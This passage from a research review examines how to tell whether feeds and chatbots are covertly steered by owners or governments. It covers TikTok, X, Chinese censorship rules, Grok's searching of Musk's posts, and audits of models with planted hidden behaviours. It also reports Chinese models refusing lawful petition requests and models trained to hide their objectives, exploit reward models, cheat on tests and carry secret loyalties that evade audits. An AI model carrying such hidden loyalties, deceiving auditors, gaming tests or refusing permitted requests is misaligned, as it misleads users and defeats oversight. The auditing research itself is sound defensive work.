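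In an earlier preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the obvious innocent explanations for the skew. They simulated 48 simple rankers that chose videos by public measures such as likes, comments, shares or the creator's followers, and some of the rankers also favoured newer videos. None produced a Republican skew as large as TikTok's, and most of the measures would have favoured Democrats. The researchers also sampled comments to see which side engaged with each video, in case Democrats enjoy Republican videos more than Republicans enjoy Democratic ones. After they allowed for this, Democratic accounts were still 2.8 times as likely as Republican ones to receive a video from the other side.

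These checks rule out much more than the other TikTok audits do, but they can't rule out signals that only TikTok can see, particularly how long people keep watching. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that, to explain the skew, such a signal would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as comments, likes, plays and shares combined, or 98 times as strongly as likes alone. They think this is unlikely. But the multiples are large partly because Republican videos had only a small lead on the public measures. Angry videos might keep people watching much longer without earning many more likes, and anti-Democratic videos accounted for much of the skew.

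An accuser would also have to explain whom the skew served. ByteDance had an obvious business reason to prefer Trump. He had tried to force a sale of TikTok in 2020 but opposed a ban during the 2024 campaign, while President Biden had signed the law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban. Beijing's preference is harder to guess, since Trump was promising steep tariffs on Chinese goods. Motive is weak evidence of steering, because almost any partisan skew would benefit someone. If the feed had favoured Democrats, critics could have accused ByteDance of courting the administration that would enforce the law.

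The timing of the skew might have been better evidence. A skew that appeared only after Trump changed his position would be suspicious, while one that had existed for years would suggest that the audience or the ranker's design was the cause. The audit can't distinguish the two because its first accounts started on 30 April 2024, six days after Biden signed the law.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites its researchers' 2023 audit of YouTube, which found a left-leaning skew in American political recommendations. Neither that skew nor the pro-Republican one found on TikTok shows that Google or ByteDance ordered its engineers to help a party. A later audit also suggests that TikTok's recommendations can change over time. Using 68 dummy accounts, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) found that recommendations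 on US politics drifted gradually towards videos with an opposing stance, not towards right-leaning content as in earlier audits. Its researchers suggest that events in the country may be the cause.

### Elon Musk's posts and X's feed

X raises the same question with an American owner, Elon Musk, who posts frequently on the platform and openly backed Trump in 2024. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic examined engagement with his account in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (2024). They found that engagement rose sharply around 13 July 2024, after which his posts received 138% more views and 238% more reposts. Other prominent accounts also gained, but Musk's gained more.

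To find such a break, a program splits a record at each possible date and picks the split with the greatest difference between the periods before and after. Like a behavioural canary, this can date a change but can't distinguish between causes that arrived together. On 13 July a gunman shot at Trump during a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed him the same day. Musk became one of Trump's most important supporters, and millions of people suddenly had a reason to read his posts. Comparing his account with others can't rule out this explanation, because the other accounts were active during the same news but their owners hadn't taken on a similar role.

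Reposts per view of Musk's posts rose by about 42%, which looks more like a surge of real interest than X pushing his posts at people who didn't care about them, since that should have made views rise faster than reposts. X could still have boosted the posts by showing them to more of his admirers. A surge of interest would also lead an ordinary ranker to promote them further.

By the same reasoning, Graham and Andrejevic's comparison of political accounts gives more cause for suspicion. After the break, Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones but did not gain more likes or reposts. A change in ranking might produce that pattern, but so might a wave of curious readers who looked at Republican posts after the shooting and didn't react to them.

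Experiments can separate some of these causes by assigning feeds at random, so that differences between the groups don't come from differences in who uses the platform. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some questions, including the criminal investigations into Trump. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change, apparently because they kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

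The experiment is evidence against the sceptics' claim that X's users alone cause its skew, but it doesn't show that Musk wanted the result. Twitter's feed leaned the same way before he bought the company in October 2022. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a study by Huszár and colleagues, published earlier that year, which compared ordinary users with a group that Twitter had randomly kept off its algorithm. The algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied. Musk may have inherited a tilt that came from engagement, and he may have increased it. To find out, someone would have to run the same experiment before and after a suspected change.

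### The Paris investigation of X

French investigators have powers that auditors lack. On 3 February 2026, police and Europol officers searched X's office in Paris. The allegations included boosting engagement for far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which drew on reporting by Deutsche Welle. The investigation also covered Grok's Holocaust denial and sexualised deepfakes. X has denied manipulating its algorithm and called the case politically motivated.

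Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he didn't appear. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The office asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If they fail to appear, the judges can do this by issuing a warrant. Under French law, formal investigation requires serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offence, but it is not a finding of guilt.

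The judges had apparently not taken that step against Musk by late August, when the latest report on the case appeared. In that report, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, Noude (2026) wrote that Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for it in a book due out on 2 September. A prosecutor's request is not evidence that anyone altered the ranker. The case also combines very different allegations, so even a conviction might concern Grok's images and leave the question of the feed open. The case matters for attribution because the judges may obtain internal messages, which they can seize, and can question the people who wrote them.

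### Evidence that would establish attribution

To prove that an owner skewed a feed, an investigator would have to connect the skew to the owner's decision. The investigator would first need to show that the ranker causes the skew, either with a randomised experiment or by replaying old recommendations from the company's records. Ibrahim and Girmay point out that only a platform's own logs can separate the ranker's effect from that of the audience's behaviour. With TikTok's logs from 2024, an investigator could check whether watch time explains the extra Republican videos. If it does, there would be little reason to suspect that anyone ordered the skew.

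The investigator would then look for the change itself, which in Musk's case means anything that affected the ranking of his posts around 13 July 2024. A rule that named his account would be very strong evidence. A new weight for replies across the whole platform would prove little unless messages showed that staff had chosen it for its effect on him. Exact times would also help, because if views of his posts jumped on the morning of the 13th, hours before the shooting, news of the shooting could not explain the jump.

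Some skews will have no record of a deliberate change because the ranker learned them from users. An executive might notice such a skew, find it useful and decide not to fix it. Users would have good reason to object, but this would not be covert steering, which requires a deliberate change. Only internal documents or testimony could show whether the owner introduced a skew deliberately, knowingly left it in place or never noticed it.

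Insiders have come closer to providing this evidence than auditors have. In 2019 the *Guardian* published leaked guidelines in which TikTok instructed its moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square and other subjects sensitive to Beijing, as the Network Contagion Research Institute recounts. TikTok replied that it had already retired the guidelines. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after a post by President Biden got more views than one of Musk's. Users' tastes and the supply of videos can't explain a written instruction to censor or a multiplier applied only to Musk's account.

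The TikTok guidelines may have been out of date, and Platformer relied on unnamed sources. But an investigator could check either report against company files, because each describes a specific act. A ByteDance document ordering staff to hide videos about Xinjiang would establish that the company had steered its feed. An investigator would need further evidence to show whether Beijing had asked for this or ByteDance had acted on its own to avoid trouble.

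## What comparisons of chatbots by country and language have found

Chatbots are easier to compare than feeds because an auditor can ask ten chatbots the same question and compare their answers. A feed can only show what people have uploaded, so a shortage of videos about Tibet has many possible causes. Any skew in Chinese models also has an obvious possible cause, because the Chinese government publishes rules on what a chatbot may say. Researchers have used these comparisons to find out how much those rules affect the answers people get outside China, and whether American models are skewed in similar ways.

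### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) sets out the most important articles. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. Article 21 punishes violations under existing laws on cybersecurity and data. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank.

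The filing turns broad political language into instructions for engineers. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a company's filing must include its guidelines for vetting training data, the questions it used to test the model, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model cut an answer short. In May 2025 a standards committee under the regulator published 31 criteria for a model's outputs. Sample test questions that appear to come from the same committee treat promoting democracy in Taiwan as a threat to national unity.

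Anyone can read the law, but companies don't publish their keyword lists or test questions, and outsiders don't know exactly what the regulator accepts. A foreigner who had read the law could predict that a Chinese chatbot would avoid the Tiananmen massacre, but could hardly have predicted that DeepSeek would refuse to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall. It may have refused because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

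Many foreign users also don't know that they are using a Chinese model. The licences on Chinese open-weight models often let a company build a product without saying what it runs on, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such products can inherit DeepSeek's restrictions without their users' knowledge. The elements of covert steering can then be spread across several parties. The Chinese developer deliberately makes its model comply with the law, the Chinese government benefits, and a company in Japan or Germany sells the result under its own name. Perhaps none of them set out to deceive anyone, but the user still doesn't know about the restrictions or where they came from.

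### How often models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

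The gaps that decades of censorship have left in Chinese training text may innocently explain some of the difference between Chinese and American models, but probably not all of it. If they were the whole cause, asking the questions in English should have removed most of the difference. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between the two groups. Chinese companies may also have had weaker technology or different customers, but the two groups behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the quality of the model.

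ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least. This is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM came from an academic group, which may have been less cautious anyway. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

Comparing a model's responses only with its own avoids most of the differences between companies. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, and counted how often four Chinese and four American models refused.

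| Where the request was set | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it pointed the user to official channels instead.

The American models serve as a control, since OpenAI and Anthropic have no duty to protect Beijing. These models also refused more often when the request concerned China, perhaps because organising a petition there can be dangerous, and Chinese models may share some of that caution. The gap in refusals between China and the foreign democracy was 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, so this kind of caution leaves about 39 points unexplained. That figure is rough because there were only four models on each side.

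Refusal rates also depended on the type of request. Chinese models refused 24% of requests to express support for the government but 54% of requests to organise people in support of it. American models also refused more often when a request involved organising, but the increase was only about half as large. Scholars of Chinese censorship have long argued that the state is more concerned about collective action than criticism. A bias in favour of the government would not by itself explain why a model refuses to organise a rally for it.

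Comparing whole groups of models was much less reliable. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models refused political requests more than American models did, after allowing for how often each group refused other harmful requests. They found a difference of 18 points, but about a quarter of all possible ways to split the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. A claim about how Chinese and American models differ can therefore depend on which models the auditor picked.

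Counting only refusals can also make models look much more open than they are. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between China and the foreign democracy was 42 points smaller. But in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English, the models dodged the request, for instance by directing the user to an official channel.

### Official talking points in four languages

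A model can answer every question and still repeat propaganda. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that the three DeepSeek models it tested repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the four American models did. The ratio alone doesn't show how often users would encounter these narratives, since rates of 4% and 1% would give the same ratio as 40% and 10%.

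CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking uses a fixed set of questions. It scores each answer by the percentage of the party's talking points the answer agrees with, then averages the scores. If a question about Xinjiang has ten talking points on its list, an answer that agrees with three of them scores 30%. A model that averages 26% could be including a few talking points in every answer, or it could be repeating the full party line on about a quarter of the questions and none of it on the rest. The second pattern would be easier for users to notice.

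Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since its September report, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones in that report.

Kimi's answers are more slanted in Chinese, which is evidence against the fear that Chinese chatbots are designed to win over foreigners. If Moonshot had wanted to do that, it would have concentrated on the languages foreigners use. Kimi's scores look more like those of a model that had to satisfy a Chinese regulator, or had absorbed official views from Chinese text. Chinese speakers in Malaysia or Canada would still get the more slanted answers, but that could happen without anyone targeting them. Alibaba's Qwen3 doesn't follow this pattern. Colville and colleagues found that it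 aggressively defended Beijing's conduct in Xinjiang in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi.

CAISI has a national interest in these results. When it published the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre had to test Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but it didn't have to test American models for agreement with Washington's. Including American models in the test was good practice, because the results show that ordinary models repeat Chinese narratives far less often. But the test doesn't measure whether a chatbot favours the United States. Researchers elsewhere could test for that by writing a list of American narratives.

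Newer results are scarce. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capability, security and safeguards against misuse. Neither reported on censorship. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and asked whether it would test for propaganda in future.

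The Kimi scores don't support a claim in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that CAISI has found agreement with Beijing deepening with every new Chinese model. Kimi K2 Thinking came out after R1-0528, yet it was no worse in Chinese and was less censored in English.

### Products built on Chinese models

In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville and colleagues at the China Media Project, a research group, tested models from ten companies, including foreign products built on Chinese models. They found none "completely free of Chinese information guidance". One of the models, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, came from Abeja, a listed Japanese company with backing from Google and Nvidia and a grant from Japan's economy ministry. When the researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it once replied that it was "developed by Alibaba Cloud" and was inclined to support the Chinese government's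 position. It acknowledged that Japan had occupied a group of disputed islands when they used the islands' Japanese name, but said the islands had been Chinese since ancient times when they added the Chinese name.

NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims, runs on DeepSeek's V3. It gave a balanced answer to a question in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the question had a stray apostrophe in "its", the chatbot declared Taiwan an inalienable part of China. Colville and colleagues think typos and certain languages can make a retrained model revert to its earlier behaviour. A company that tested its product with only a few correctly spelled questions would miss this.

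Local owners can also add their own restrictions. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when answering in English, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. Indian models built on DeepSeek refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. The Chinese developers probably did not add these restrictions, since Alibaba, which developed Qwen2.5, has little reason to hide abuses in Emirati-run prisons.

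Colville and colleagues chose sensitive questions and usually asked each one three times when an answer looked doubtful. This method can show that a behaviour exists, but not how common it is. That may be why they found that the downloaded version of Kimi K2 Thinking followed Beijing's line closely, while CAISI's score for English was only 7%. Their finding that no product was completely free of Chinese guidance also needs a control, since an American model might fail such a strict test too.

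To expose a Qwen model's hidden rules, Colville and colleagues started its reasoning with a sentence they had written about remembering what its training had taught it to say about China. The model continued with a list that started with keeping the answer positive. But the researchers' sentence implied that there were rules, and a language model will readily invent a plausible list, so this method also needs a control, such as the same sentence about France. If that produced rules about praising France, the China list would be worthless as evidence; otherwise, the method would be much more convincing.

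### When a derived model loses the censorship

Companies can build on a Chinese model in two ways that affect censorship differently. They can train its weights further, as Abeja did, or train a different model on its answers, which is called distillation. In July 2026 Cyril Gorlla, founder of the American company CTGT, reported a test of distillation in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, writing as cgorlla. CTGT had trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS on finance problems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher.

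CTGT then asked 152 matched pairs of questions, such as one about China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four American models graded the answers from 0 to 100, and their grades agreed closely with 96 grades given by people. On the core political questions, the grades for DeepSeek's answers about Chinese subjects differed by about 45 points from those for its answers about the matched subjects. For every model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, this gap was within one point of the gap for the American model it started from.

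Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, wrote that the findings undercut one of the US government's main concerns. The headline overstates the result, because GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's censorship for CTGT to undo. The test showed that GPT-OSS didn't pick up the censorship from finance training that never mentioned China. That is useful to a bank that wants a cheap model for pricing options, but it doesn't show Abeja's customers whether further training will remove censorship from Qwen. Gorlla says the company plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in reassuring customers, although it has published its questions and code for others to check.

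Distillation can pass on political behaviour when the training examples are broader. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues that found the censorship of DeepSeek's R1 in models distilled from it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports similar, often more extreme biases in a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's answers. Llama is American, so starting from an American model doesn't guarantee that a product is free of these biases. A buyer needs to know which weights a product started from and what its developer trained it on, and should then test the finished product.

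### Insecure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether R1 wrote worse software for people the Chinese government dislikes, a more worrying possibility than refusals. Its researchers ran the raw weights on their own systems, so any effect had to come from the model and not from filters on DeepSeek's servers.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and placed a short instruction before each one, describing whom the code was for. The instruction had 121 versions. Some named an American company, some named a place such as Taiwan, and one was neutral. The researchers sent each combination of task and instruction five times, making 30,250 requests per model, and another AI model judged how secure each program was.

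R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is 43%, which amounts to about eight more vulnerable programs per 100.

Each wording produced 250 answers, from 50 tasks with five repeats. So 68 of the 250 programs for Tibet were vulnerable, compared with about 48 if the neutral wording also had 250. The whole result rests on about 20 extra programs. If every answer were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

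√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375

The standard error is about 3.75 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true increase could be from about 1 to 16 points. On its own, the result would just pass the usual 5% significance test.

But the answers aren't independent, because each task appears five times. If R1 nearly always handled a given task the same way, 250 answers would contain little more information than 50, and the interval would be more than twice as wide. Comparing the two wordings task by task would recover some of the lost precision, since both used the same tasks. CrowdStrike published only the totals, so outside researchers can't make this comparison.

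CrowdStrike also compared 120 wordings with the neutral one. Even if none of them had any effect, about six would pass a 5% test by chance. The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by 120, so with samples of this size, a difference would have to be about 13 points to pass. The 8.2-point difference for Tibet is well below that, and it would still be too small if the 19% baseline had no sampling error.

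CrowdStrike says several wordings mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, produced significant differences. It doesn't say how it tested these differences or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. If most of the wordings about Tibet shifted the results in the same direction, combining them would give much stronger evidence than the most quoted one alone.

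The AI judge's errors also cast doubt on the result. It agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 programs CrowdStrike checked, so its error rate of about 9% is roughly the size of the effect. Random errors would mostly obscure a real difference. But if the judge was harsher on programs full of references to Tibet, it could have created a false difference, unless CrowdStrike hid those references from it.

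The result for Falun Gong is much more reliable. R1 refused to write code for the movement in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed, and that gap is too large for sampling error to explain. Sometimes R1 worked out a full plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. R1 refused even when the raw weights were run with no outside filter, so the refusals came from training. They are consistent with what Chinese law requires of companies.

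CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's values may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected its work in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces bad behaviour in unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike could test this explanation with data it already has, because one of its prompts describes a customer run by the Islamic State, a group Beijing has no special reason to sabotage. If R1 also writes worse code for that customer, a general association with bad people becomes more likely. That explanation would be weaker if the effect appeared only for Beijing's opponents, though the insecure code could still be a side effect of political training.

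### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

The clearest example of a chatbot consulting its owner's political views is an American model, xAI's Grok 4. Days after its release on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The British programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's visible record of its work showed that it had searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict.

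Willison got Grok to print its hidden instructions, which didn't include consulting Musk. He suspected that Grok had inferred that it should do so because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it didn't search for Musk's views. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. It said that when asked for its opinion, Grok reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company. xAI said it had changed the instructions to stop this.

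The explanation fits Willison's evidence, but a few conversations can't establish it. An auditor could have tested it by telling Grok that a different company had built it and checking whether the searches for Musk stopped. That would show how the habit worked but not how it arose. During training, xAI might have rewarded answers that pleased Musk, which would leave no trace in the hidden instructions, so training records would be better evidence of the habit's origin.

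Grok and DeepSeek's R1 each behaved in a way that suited its owner or its owner's government, and in both cases the most plausible explanation is an unplanned side effect. Anyone who accepts that explanation from xAI, which had an interest in giving it, has no good reason to reject it for R1's insecure code, where an American security company proposed it. Grok's behavior was much easier to detect because users could see it search for Musk's views. If those views had been in its training data instead, Grok could have repeated them without searching.

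### Other American and European models

Some American models favour a government that has no control over them. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were friendlier to Beijing when answering in Chinese than in English. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes research in which models from four big American companies often refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised leaders of democracies.

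Chinese state media are part of the text that models learn from, and safety training can make a model less likely to insult powerful people, so these results are not good evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic is working for Beijing. They are useful as a control for tests of Chinese models. If Claude is more favorable to Beijing in Chinese, then some of Kimi's gap between Chinese and English probably has the same cause. The results also show that a government might influence a foreign chatbot without owning it, by filling the web with its own material. Colville and colleagues cite a think tank's finding that a fifth of the answers four popular chatbots gave about Ukraine contained propaganda from sources attributed to the Russian state.

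European auditors have found large skews in American and European products too. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, as voting guides. In 56% of cases, they recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. These parties were bitter opponents, and it is hard to think of an owner who would want to help both. The skew more likely arose because they were among the most talked-about parties, so the models' training data contained more about them. Whatever the cause, a Dutch voter could reasonably object to foreign companies' products narrowing an election like this.

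Many people would have suspected Beijing if a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek had sent 56% of Dutch voters to two parties, but the figure alone would have been no better evidence of covert steering than it is in Google's case.

Little of this work tests whether American models protect American interests. Liu and colleagues' experiment does so in a small way, because its requests for help with petitions in a foreign democracy covered cities such as Washington and Atlanta. American models refused none of those requests, so they showed no sign of protecting their own government. But petitions are legal and common in the United States, and the government has no reason to stop a chatbot from helping with one. A Brazilian or Indian auditor would learn more by asking about American drone strikes, surveillance of foreigners or support for past coups, along with matched questions about other countries.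 The auditor could also ask about the companies themselves, including their lawsuits and lobbying, since an owner may care more about its own reputation than about its government's.

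## Whether audits can find steering designed to stay hidden

DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen massacre is easy to find, because anyone who asks about the massacre will see it. An owner who wanted to avoid notice could instead train a model to behave normally on most subjects and to deny having any bias. If an audit of that model found nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was honest or the audit was too weak.

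Researchers get around this problem by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can score the auditors and compare their methods.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early exercise of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers used invented documents to teach a model about the errors of its reward model, a program that grades answers during post-training. The model learned to exploit these errors, and the researchers then trained it not to admit what it was doing. Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with it.

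*The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that three teams succeeded. One method was to examine the model's internal activity, which pointed to concepts connected with reward-model errors and then led to the invented documents in the training data. Searching the training data by meaning sometimes led to the same documents. The model was also more likely to reveal its hidden objective when it wrote the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's.

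The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Because this was one team working on one model, the result doesn't establish that more access would have helped or that other teams would need it, though people often cite it as evidence that auditors need inside access.

### AuditBench

In a later and much larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only on certain subjects. One of these is a secret loyalty (a planted, undisclosed disposition to serve a particular party), in this case a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

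The researchers trained each behaviour into some copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using conversations that demonstrated it, and into others using invented documents that described it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which a competent attacker would prevent. The researchers therefore used automated questioning to extract admissions and trained the models not to repeat them. This training had a milder and a stronger version, so each behaviour ended up in four models.

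The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
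| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus automated prefilling, which writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus automated sampling of the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus automated completion of raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools are black-box, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the exercise with four teams, because ordinary users can't start a chatbot's answer for it or make it write their side of the conversation. An auditor needs the weights or an unusually permissive developer service to do either. The 35.5% for ordinary chat better indicates what someone testing a closed product could achieve, though even that agent could set some of the model's standing instructions.

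The three tools also did well only when a second AI model wrote dozens of varied prompts for them. When the agent wrote its own prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Across all the tools, it identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against admitting it. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in only 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models a real steered chatbot would resemble, so an auditor shouldn't assume the higher figure applies.

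Repeating an audit helps less than the averages suggest, because success rates vary widely between behaviours and models. Audits using chat alone found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs on one of the models sceptical of AI regulation. At that lower rate, five independent runs would have a 28% chance of finding the behaviour at least once, compared with 89% if every run had the average 35.5% chance of success.

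### Why a good tool may not help

Some tools produced clear evidence of a hidden behaviour, yet the agent did no better when it had them. One of the three reasons Sheshadri and colleagues give is that the agent often neglected a useful tool. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

Tools also distracted the auditing agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents without them, and spent much of that questioning on ideas from the summaries. The honesty tool made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

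The last difficulty was forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A person who already suspected cheating could have checked for it in minutes.

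AuditBench's scores are a limited guide to real audits. The agent knew that every target had a hidden behaviour, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor may be looking at an honest model, where each wrong guess could become a false accusation. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tests a way of amplifying a suspected bias before an audit. Its rule is stricter because the auditing agent's final report must name the exact preference, such as one for owls or Fanta.

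*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better version of the honesty tool, with success rates of about 83% to 91% on models trained from documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. So the poor result in the table came from one version of the technique, although the new figures don't cover the models that learned from demonstrations, which were harder to audit.

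Some of the planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using the ordinary Qwen3-14B as a control. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the control did. The paper's own method, which retrains a small part of the model, worked on all seven.

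### Starting from a list of principals

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits of models with a narrow secret loyalty detected almost nothing unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured, and little even then.

Auditors should start with a list of likely principals. AuditBench's agents had more trouble thinking of the right explanation than checking it, and a list gives auditors specific candidates to check instead of an open-ended search. The list for an American chatbot should include its developer's chief executive and largest investors and the US government, just as the list for a Chinese chatbot should include the Chinese government.

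To test whether a model is loyal to a suspected party, an auditor needs matched controls. If the auditor suspects loyalty to Russia, for example, these could be parallel questions about Turkey, India and France. For an open-weight model, the auditor can also ask the version it was built from the same questions.

The controls should vary the user as well as the subject. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, which ordinary chat rarely exposed. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users kept claiming to be from Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

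A list also keeps the number of answers the auditor must collect manageable. Suppose a loyalty raises the rate of favourable answers from 20% to 30%, and the auditor checks the 25 high-priority names in Banerjee's estimate. After dividing the 5% significance threshold by 25, the auditor needs about 580 answers per arm, or 29,000 in total. Checking all 2,000 names on his longest list would take about 3.8 million. Both figures assume that the loyalty appears in the conversations the auditor chose. If the model favours its principal only in rare circumstances, the auditor could test the right name and still miss the loyalty.

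### Reading internal activity

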